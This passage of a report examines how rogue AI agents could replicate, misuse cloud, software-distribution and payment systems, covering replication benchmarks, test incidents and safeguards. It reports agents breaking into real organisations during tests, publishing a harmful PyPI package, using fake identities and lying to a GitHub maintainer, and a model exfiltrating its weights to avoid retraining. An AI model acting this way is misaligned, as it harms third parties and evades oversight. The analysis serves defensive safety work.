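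Restricting an agent to approved systems doesn't solve this problem, because the agent can do damage inside one of them. OpenAI's agents had permission to use the package store they overloaded in July 2026, at least for downloading software. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that a list of permitted destinations would not have flagged their messages there, since the store was on the list, and suggests a narrower permission that would let agents read from the store but not write to it. That would have suited the task, as any permission should. A person with too much access may never use most of it, but an agent that keeps trying things until something works is quite likely to find out what its credential allows.

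### Can a model set up copies of itself?

To keep running after its operator cuts it off, an agent has to get computing power beyond the machines it already has. METR described in 2024 how rogue agents might acquire resources, evade shutdown and multiply, and several groups have tried to measure whether models could carry out these steps.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made the first broad attempt to measure whether AI models can replicate themselves. *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping control of the new machines for long periods. AISI tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks in isolated environments, simulating outside services where it could. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of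 the 20 families, but on only nine when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks.

The models were good at renting computers. They could navigate providers' websites and choose machines of the right size. In one task, they had to sign up for a simulated Amazon account with email and text-message checks. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but every model failed a simple identity check that required documents and a photograph. AISI concluded that the models would struggle to use the traditional financial system without human help.

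That failure is little reason for confidence now. The models could not produce convincing images, and AISI expected scores on the check to improve substantially because better image generators came out soon after its tests. By the third quarter of 2025, AISI reported progress on several of the abilities, though only in controlled, simplified settings. *SOCK* (September 2025), a separate benchmark, found that eight models completed 26 of 40 combinations of model and task (65%), also in a controlled environment.

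These benchmarks mostly scored the steps one by one. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety group Palisade Research, published a test of the whole sequence. In each run, one machine held the agent and a set of model weights, and another ran a web application the researchers had built with a deliberate flaw. They used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break into the second machine, copy the model and its harness across, and start them. A run succeeded if the copy then answered requests.

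| Model | Released | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude and GPT scores therefore measure skill at installing a model. To copy itself, a Claude or GPT agent would first have to steal its own weights from its developer.

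Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. This makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, but the refusals were inconsistent and depended partly on how the prompt described the task. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. But the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, from 2 successes in 36 to 29 in 36, is far too large to be chance.

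The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the first copy, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Multiplied together, these rates give about a one in a thousand chance of making all three with one attempt at each. An agent that could keep retrying would have a better chance. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from one prompt and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers shut it down.

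The test conditions favoured the agent. Each target had one easy flaw, no working defences and a login stored where real applications seldom keep one. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that the machine had suitable GPUs. Few servers on the internet have them, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that are also vulnerable. On the other hand, they didn't train any model for the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, is newer than any OpenAI model they tested.

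*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, still rates autonomous replication as speculative. It bases this rating on two 2025 studies that support opposite conclusions. One is RepliBench, and the other is a study in which Pan and colleagues had a model try to copy itself to a machine it could already use. The model succeeded in 70% of trials, according to Air and colleagues. The review's objection that nobody had shown the full sequence is now partly out of date. Its larger objection still holds, because no study has shown an agent obtaining its own resources, avoiding detection and continuing to spread against realistic obstacles.

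It is also unclear whether an agent would try to replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues instructed theirs to do so. They note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other experiments have produced attempts by putting models under particular pressures. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials. The behaviour is therefore possible, but we can infer little from this about how often it would occur in ordinary use.

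Although scores have improved, developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once included it among the thresholds for applying stricter safeguards but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release. These decisions are harder to defend now that the best models no longer score close to zero.

### Rules on knowing the customer

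If agents can rent computers but struggle to prove who they are, stricter identity checks are an obvious safeguard. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed such checks, mainly with foreign hackers in mind. BIS said the rule would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes similar to those in other industries. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* adds that providers would have had to verify foreign customers and report certain transactions involving large AI models.

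The proposal had not become law when the policy database AGORA last collected its text in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Two members of Congress introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, IANS reports in *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

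A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to computing power, though for a different purpose. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls previously did not stop data centres from renting out advanced chips to customers in countries that could not buy them without a licence. Suppliers now need a licence to provide such chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises data centre operators to review how they check customers. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

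The rule gives providers a reason to find out where their largest customers are headquartered. It would do little about a rogue agent renting a handful of GPUs, because the threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100 chips, while Qwen3.5-122B needs only two.

Britain also brought Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle under closer supervision in July 2026 by designating them as critical suppliers to its financial sector, as Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026) reports. The purpose is to protect financial stability if a cloud provider fails, which is a separate problem from who its customers are.

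The first objection to mandatory checks is their cost. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the American proposal could be burdensome and that its definition of cloud services was "expansive". The definition would have covered, for example, services that look up web addresses or deliver web pages faster. An agent can't run a large model on those services, so much of the expense would do nothing to reduce this particular danger. A rule limited to GPU rental would cost less and target the danger more closely.

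Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because a provider that checks identity documents may have to store them, and those records attract thieves. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Popular AI and Geudens, 2026) makes this argument about identity checks in general, citing the theft of data on about 1.2 million people from a supplier to Belgian municipalities. The supplier worked for recycling centres, so the case is only an analogy, but a cloud company would face the same risk. Stolen documents could also help someone else pass another company's identity check.

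Resale makes any check easier to avoid. A reseller buys computing power in bulk and rents it to its own customers, so the original provider may not know who is using its machines. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers ran checks too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* lists this requirement among the significant burdens on the industry, but without it the check would apply mainly to customers who chose to buy directly.

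Even a perfect identity check would cover only purchases. ROME ran on its developers' own cloud machines, and the copies in the May 2026 experiments went to computers the agent had broken into, so verifying every customer would have prevented neither. Quotas and abuse detection cover more cases because they also apply when a genuine customer's agent, or an intruder, is controlling the account.

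## Software distribution and device management

An agent that controlled a software supplier's distribution channel could send commands to millions of computers without breaking into them one by one, because their owners have agreed in advance to run what the supplier sends. Renting or stealing a server would give the agent only one more computer.

### How one command reaches many machines

Most software now updates itself. A program regularly checks its maker's server for a new version, then downloads and installs it, often without asking the user. This is mostly a good thing, since millions of machines would otherwise have known security flaws. But anyone who can publish an update can run code on every machine that installs it. The attackers behind NotPetya did this in 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program.

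Programmers similarly rely on code that other people wrote and shared through public registries. A modern program may include hundreds of these pieces of code, called packages. Anyone can open an account and publish packages on PyPI, the main registry for the Python programming language.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows how fast a harmful package can spread. Attackers used a stolen credential to publish harmful versions of LiteLLM, a package installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Computers downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes they were available, or about 780 times a minute. PyPI calculated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were automatically taking the newest version. The rest avoided the harmful versions because their owners had set them to use a particular older one.

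Device-management systems are a third channel, which companies use for their own equipment. A firm with 50,000 laptops and phones can't send a technician to each, so it enrols them in a system such as Microsoft's Intune. Administrators can then use a web console to install programs, change settings or erase a device, for example when a phone is lost. A console usually reaches fewer machines than a popular software update, but they all belong to one organisation, which may be unable to work without them.

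### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes and several days

The best evidence of how far an update can reach comes from an accident at CrowdStrike. The company sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers a small file meant to help the software recognise new attacks. Windows machines that loaded the file hit an error and crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after sending it.

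By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but most of the others crashed again whenever they started and so could not download the corrected version. Somebody usually had to start each machine in a repair mode and delete the file by hand, often after looking up a recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online by 25 July, six days later. Repairing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work for one person.

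The time *T* in the loss calculation was therefore days for many customers, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little over an hour. Withdrawing it sooner would have left fewer machines to repair but would not have shortened each repair.

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so an agent that a supplier trusted with its updates could cause a similar outage just by making a mistake in one. The outage doesn't show whether an agent could get permission to publish CrowdStrike's updates, or what it would do with that permission.

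### Stryker: a console turned on its owner

According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, attackers erased thousands of devices at Stryker, an American manufacturer of medical equipment, in March 2026 by abusing Intune, the company's own device management console. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reports that employees around the world could not work and had to go home. Handala, a group backed by Iran, claimed responsibility.

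The number of devices is uncertain. An unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that nearly 80,000 were erased between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, and the security firm SOCRadar repeats that figure. That would be more than 400 a minute. Stryker had not publicly confirmed the full sequence of the attack when SOCRadar described it. There is better evidence that the attack involved a device-management system, since CISA (2026) cited it a week later when urging American organisations to secure theirs.

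Investigators found a malicious file that the attackers had used to hide their activity, but Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) say it could not spread. An ordinary command from an account authorized to issue it seems to have caused the destruction.

The attack did not spread beyond Stryker's internal Microsoft systems. The company said its medical products remained safe to use because they ran on separate systems or had no connection. But shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that used implants made to fit a particular patient.

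Stryker was still bringing production lines back on 23 March, and its operations were fully restored by 10 April (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*). The company therefore took up to a month to recover from about three hours of commands. The attack also had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings.

An agent could do similar damage by accident. If a company used one to manage its laptops, the agent would have a console credential and could erase the wrong group of devices, much as Replit's agent deleted a live database.

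### Anthropic searches its records

The evidence about agents and software distribution comes from tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July 2026, and by the next day it had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

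In each test, the agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the prompt incorrectly stated that the agent had no internet access.

The AI agent Anthropic used for this first search missed a set of relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident and describes a much wider search. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

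| Model | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An unrelated party's system, including one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, including hundreds of user records | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
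| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, 15 systems that installed its package, and a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Systems of unrelated companies | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Finding only seven such runs among 481 million transcripts is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this given the chance, because many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking and most agents had no open connection to misuse. Anthropic also used its own model to check its models. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

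### A harmful package on PyPI

Mythos 5 committed to publishing a harmful package on PyPI after fewer than 70 actions, expecting the fictional target to install it. It did not publish anything until about action 1,400, and spent much of the time in between trying to open an account. It looked for money to pay for a phone number and failed, then found another way to register. PyPI's sign-up checks therefore made registration much harder for the agent but did not prevent it.

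The package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into its owner's live database.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic says it was available for about an hour, but the journalist Hakan checked PyPI's public log and found that the registry had quarantined it within 18 minutes (*Edition 14*, 2026).

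Few machines ran the package, partly because it was removed quickly and partly because it was new, so nobody depended on it. At LiteLLM's rate, it would have been downloaded about 14,000 times in 18 minutes. An agent's leverage on a registry depends largely on whose name the code appears under, and Mythos 5 had only a name it had just registered.

### What the models made of their surroundings

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that claim, saying it had relied too heavily on the beliefs stated in the models' output.

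Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. When the security scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted actors. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly concluded that the systems were real after only 1% of its actions.

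Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When the agent was about to commit to its plan, signs that the target was real raised how often it said so from about 11% to 88%, but made no clear difference to what it did. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated registry to use instead.

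This counts against the charitable explanation that a well-behaved agent was misinformed. An agent that cared whether its target was real should have become more careful as the evidence grew. The replays are not conclusive, though, because each began partway through a run, and the agent may have been continuing what it was already doing. Anthropic found direct signs of this tendency. A reminder of which systems were off limits stopped the agent 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if three turns had passed.

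Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but mistakenly assumed, without checking, that it was taking part in the exercise. In replays, the agent touched the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access cut that to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model's assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanning about 9,000 possible targets, and broke into systems belonging to unrelated companies. It then recognised a real company's name, declared that company out of bounds and stopped without anyone intervening.

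In replays from the point where the agent had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its original decision to back off, which Anthropic first took as a hopeful sign about its newer models, therefore looks more like luck.

Giving the model a way to give up worked much better. When Anthropic told it that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to end the task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had set it up incorrectly. The agent tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into somebody else's system. A working exit takes almost no effort to provide, and it might well have prevented that intrusion.

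Later models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

### The British incident

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access in its tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

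Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five (Radar Digital, *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests*, 2026). This rate is more informative than anything in Anthropic's search because AISI's agents all had internet access, but it comes from one difficult exercise with the developers' usual filters switched off. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, so that the agent thought it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

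In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. When another user said the code was malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the code with a new harmful version, claiming to have fixed a mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent had written that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test.

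This case is more worrying than the PyPI package. The agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, while Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of its four incidents. It was also trying to get code into a project that people already used. If the maintainer had agreed, the code could have reached those users under a name they trusted, as happened with LiteLLM.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and shut down all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

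Both organisations have since tightened their tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify that a test is sealed off, to confirm that it has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access"). The PyPI incident suggests that monitors should watch actions as well as reasoning. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's arguments that everything was simulated.

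### Checks on updates, packages and mass commands

A supplier can limit how far a bad update spreads by releasing updates in stages. It sends each update to a small share of machines and checks that they still work before continuing. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already staged new versions of its main program, but it began staging these small files only after the outage. Staging works best for faults that show up quickly, so code that quietly copies passwords might pass through every stage unnoticed.

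Users of a registry can get a similar benefit by waiting before they install new releases. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", for example a setting that refuses any package less than three days old. The harmful LiteLLM versions lasted less than three hours, and those of telnyx, another package attacked in the same way, lasted less than four. Harmful packages can still be found if everyone waits, because security companies scan new packages straight away, as Mythos 5's 15 installations showed. The main drawback of a cooldown is that it also delays urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them.

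PyPI also now rejects new files for any release more than two weeks old, even from someone with a valid credential (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). This protects people who have deliberately stayed with an old version, but it doesn't prevent anyone from publishing a harmful new one.

Signing lets a user's machine check who sent a piece of software and whether anyone has altered it since. The supplier attaches a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the machine checks it before installing. This doesn't show that the software is safe. CrowdStrike's faulty file did come from CrowdStrike, and an agent with authority to publish would pass the check too. PyPI's version of signing is slightly more useful here because it can reveal that a release did not come through the project's usual process.

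The most direct safeguard for consoles is a second approval. After the Stryker attack, CISA urged organisations to require more than one administrator to approve high-risk actions such as erasing devices, ExecutiveGov reports. Kok Tin Gan, chief executive of the security firm NyxLab, said the question with AI is increasingly what authority an agent has and which actions need approval (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The second approver should be a person whose account the agent can't use, since agents may accept one another's approval, as one did during the Hugging Face attack.

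A second approval can fail if the approver clicks without reading, so it also helps to cap how many devices a console can erase per hour. A cap of 100 would have limited Stryker's losses to 300 devices over the reported three hours. Companies seldom need to erase thousands of devices at once, and those that do could raise the cap in advance.

When these checks fail, the loss depends on how quickly an organisation can rebuild. Backups help only if staff can reach them without the lost machines, and a company can't be sure of that until it has tried. A useful rehearsal would assume that the management console is unavailable, because after an attack like the one on Stryker, nobody could safely use it to repair the laptops that had been erased through it.

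## Payment systems and cryptocurrency

A company could eventually repair laptops that a rogue agent had erased, but it might never recover money the agent had sent to a stranger. Recovery would depend mostly on how the money was sent. A bank transfer passes through institutions that can stop it, while some cryptocurrency payments involve no such institution.

### How an instruction moves money

Money in a bank account is an entry in the bank's records, and a payment changes those entries. Suppose a firm in Leeds owes a supplier in Manila $50,000. The firm's software sends an instruction to the firm's bank with a credential. The bank checks that the credential is valid, that the account holds enough money and that the payment is within the firm's limits, such as a daily maximum. It may ask a second employee to approve a large sum. It also compares the names with sanctions lists and looks for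 signs of fraud.

If the two banks have no accounts with each other, they use a correspondent bank, which holds money for other banks. The Leeds bank sends it a message, usually over SWIFT, a network that carries payment messages but no money. The correspondent screens the payment itself, then moves the sum from the Leeds bank's balance to the Manila bank's. The Manila bank then credits the supplier. Any bank along the way can hold the payment and ask questions.

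A sender who notices a mistake can ask for a recall, which works best before the money reaches the recipient's account. After that, the recipient's bank usually needs the recipient's consent or a legal reason to return the money, and it can't return what the recipient has already withdrawn.

### When a payment becomes final

A payment is final once nobody can undo it without the recipient's agreement or a legal order. Payment systems differ widely in how quickly payments become final, and also in who can help recover the money afterwards.

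| Kind of payment | Usual time until final | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Buyers can often dispute a payment for months | The card issuer can reclaim money from the seller |
| International bank transfer | Minutes to days | Each bank on the route, then the recipient's bank |
| Instant bank payment | Seconds | The sender's bank beforehand, the recipient's bank afterwards |
| Bitcoin or ether | Minutes to about an hour | An exchange, if the coins arrive there |
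| Stablecoin | Seconds to minutes | The issuer, which can freeze coins where they are |

The last two rows cover cryptocurrencies, which move on blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, kept by many computers so that no single operator can rewrite it. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency that a company issues and promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The recipient of a frozen stablecoin payment can't spend it, although the payment has not been reversed.

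Instant payments leave almost no time for human review. Banks in the euro area must deliver them within ten seconds at any hour, so they rely on automatic screening and limits to decide which payments go through. Both of the main American instant-payment systems cap a single payment at $10 million, which is high for most firms. Britain lets banks delay a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which gives them some time to review it.

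### Bangladesh Bank: $951 million requested, $81 million lost

The best-known test of these checks began on the night of 4 February 2016. Thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, Bangladesh's central bank, used its SWIFT credentials to send 35 payment instructions, for about $951 million in total, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it kept a dollar account. Because the instructions came over SWIFT with valid credentials, the New York Fed had no simple way to tell that thieves had written them.

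The New York Fed carried out five of the instructions, worth $101 million, and blocked the other 30, worth about $850 million, partly by luck. The thieves were sending money to a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" also appeared in the name of a shipping company under sanctions against Iran. Sanctions screening flagged the match, which led staff to look more closely.

Of the five payments that went through, one sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. The instruction misspelled the word "foundation", and Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, asked about it. The Sri Lankan bank also thought the sum suspiciously large, and the money went back. The other four payments, totaling $81 million, reached the Philippines.

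| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Requested | $951 million |
| Blocked in New York | about $850 million |
| Paid, then returned from Sri Lanka | $20 million |
| Lost through the Philippines | $81 million |

A recall might still have saved much of this money, but weekends and a holiday slowed the response. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time staff there understood what had happened, New York had closed for the weekend, and Monday was a lunar new year holiday in Manila. The Manila branch paid out most of the money on Tuesday, after Bangladesh Bank had sent requests to stop payment.

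This part of the theft needed people. Somebody had opened the receiving accounts under false names nine months before the theft, and the branch's identity checks had failed to catch it. A remittance company converted the money into pesos, and much of it went to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover. Gamblers could turn the money into chips and back into cash, leaving no account to freeze. A Philippine court later convicted the branch manager of money laundering. One casino operator returned about $15 million, reducing the loss to about $66 million. American prosecutors attributed the theft to hackers working for North Korea.

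An agent with the same credentials could have sent the same 35 instructions but would have struggled to launder the proceeds alone. However, an agent can cause a loss without keeping the money. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about $8 million in interest and accidentally sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Some of the lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank had to wait two years for an appeals court to rule in its favour. An agent handling a firm's payments could make the same kind of mistake without accomplices.

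### Binance: $6.3 billion

Banks between the order and the payout kept the Bangladesh thieves from getting most of the money. Whoever robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026 faced fewer obstacles. An exchange holds its customers' coins in wallets controlled by secret keys, and the blockchain accepts any transfer that carries a valid signature made with those keys. The thieves gained control of Binance's transfers through the internal service that signed them.

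*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's account of the five months before the hack. In June the intruders infected the computer of an engineer on the wallet team. Binance noticed, replaced the machine and reset the engineer's credentials, but the intruders had learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and infected that computer too. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of two more wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to access the signing service.

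Most of the stolen money left Binance in about 20 minutes, or more than $150 million a minute, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Binance suspended withdrawals, but the suspension covered only the usual withdrawal system, and the thieves had given themselves permission to move some assets without going through it. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after the first. During the theft, Binance had to work out a new procedure for cancelling the permissions.

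Tether and Circle, the largest stablecoin issuers, can block transfers to or from any address that holds their coins. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes and Circle froze $1.1 billion, after requests from Binance and the US government. Novaknown cites a lower early count by the analytics firm TRM Labs, of about $1.8 billion in the first 40 minutes. By either count, the two companies froze more in under an hour than the Bangladesh thieves had tried to transfer.

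They could do nothing about the rest. TRM Labs found that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them. By 3 November Binance put the total frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the thieves took. Even if the owners recover all of that, which is not certain, roughly $3.5 billion will still be missing. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses.

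### Who did it, and how much the AI mattered

People directed this theft. The FBI said North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*) and linked the theft to a campaign it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea denies this. No court has tested the attribution, but none of the competing accounts involves an AI agent acting on its own.

There is more disagreement about how much AI contributed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now". The day after the theft, before Binance had explained how it happened, Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026) relayed Eric Schiffer's warning that it signalled a wave of AI attacks. Landymore's *It Turns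 Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) blames employees' enthusiasm for AI coding, because the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when the infection occurred. The link to AI is weak, since the harmful download was a tampered copy of an ordinary software installer that the engineer could have picked up while installing almost anything.

Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, gives a more careful account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, and it fits the published sequence of events better than Zhao's remark does. Segal argues that the new element was the victim's AI tool, which the attackers could use, and that the rest of the attack used familiar methods and "none of it required a model". The tool helped the intruders get from one engineer's computer to two others, but they carried out the theft itself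 with stolen credentials that had overly broad permissions. The same theft could have happened without the tool if the intruders had found another way to reach those computers.

Segal's point matters more for a threat model than the argument over credit. An internal AI tool with wide access connects a company's machines, and a rogue agent working inside the company could use it to move between them just as a thief could. Binance rebuilt the tool afterwards. Binance's findings are preliminary, and it has hired outside experts to review them.

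Laundering the money also took people, although software did much of the routine work. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the analytics firm Elliptic followed about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought this was probably ordinary automation supervised by people, not an AI agent. Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, said that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Like the thieves in 2016, who needed casinos, those who stole from Binance apparently needed somebody to turn the proceeds into spendable money.

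### The argument against giving agents cryptocurrency

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that cryptocurrency would make harmful agents dangerous in ways that ordinary money does not. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that hold funds and move them automatically when set conditions are met. In most cases, not even their creator can change them after deployment.

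The paper's running example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Marino and Juels identify three new kinds of harm in a case like this:

- **Autonomy.** No bank stands between the agent and its money, so nobody can easily halt its payments or undo them. The contract can go on taking money from victims after the agent has stopped running.
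- **Anonymity.** Blockchain accounts carry no names, so investigators may not be able to tell which agent is responsible, or whether an agent is responsible at all.
- **Automaticity.** A contract guarantees payment on delivery, so people and companies can work for the agent without trusting it or knowing what it is.

Money helps with almost any goal, so an agent might acquire it as a step towards something else, even if nobody mentioned money in its task. There is some evidence for this. For example, Mythos 5 searched for money to pay for a phone number.

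The paper's real incidents are less alarming than its example. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 worth of ether to an attacker who had hijacked it by slipping it a command. Neither agent was rogue. The third case is ROME's mining, whose cause remains unclear. Lobstar Wilde's mistake still matters because a bank could have tried to recall the payment, which a blockchain doesn't allow.

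Marino and Juels concede that existing checks (exchanges, public records and stablecoin controls) would make the harms milder. The Binance theft, which happened after their paper, gives a much better idea of how much milder.

Freezing worked very well on part of the money. Tether's and Circle's main coins make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation, so an agent that used stablecoins would probably be using coins that the issuer can freeze. But Tether and Circle acted because a famous company and the US government asked them to during a record theft. Weeks and Kharif describe the issuers' usual practice as much less dependable. Until recently Circle generally waited for a court order, and critics have accused Tether of having no consistent policy. An agent that defrauded a few dozen people of $20,000 would be unlikely to get the same attention.

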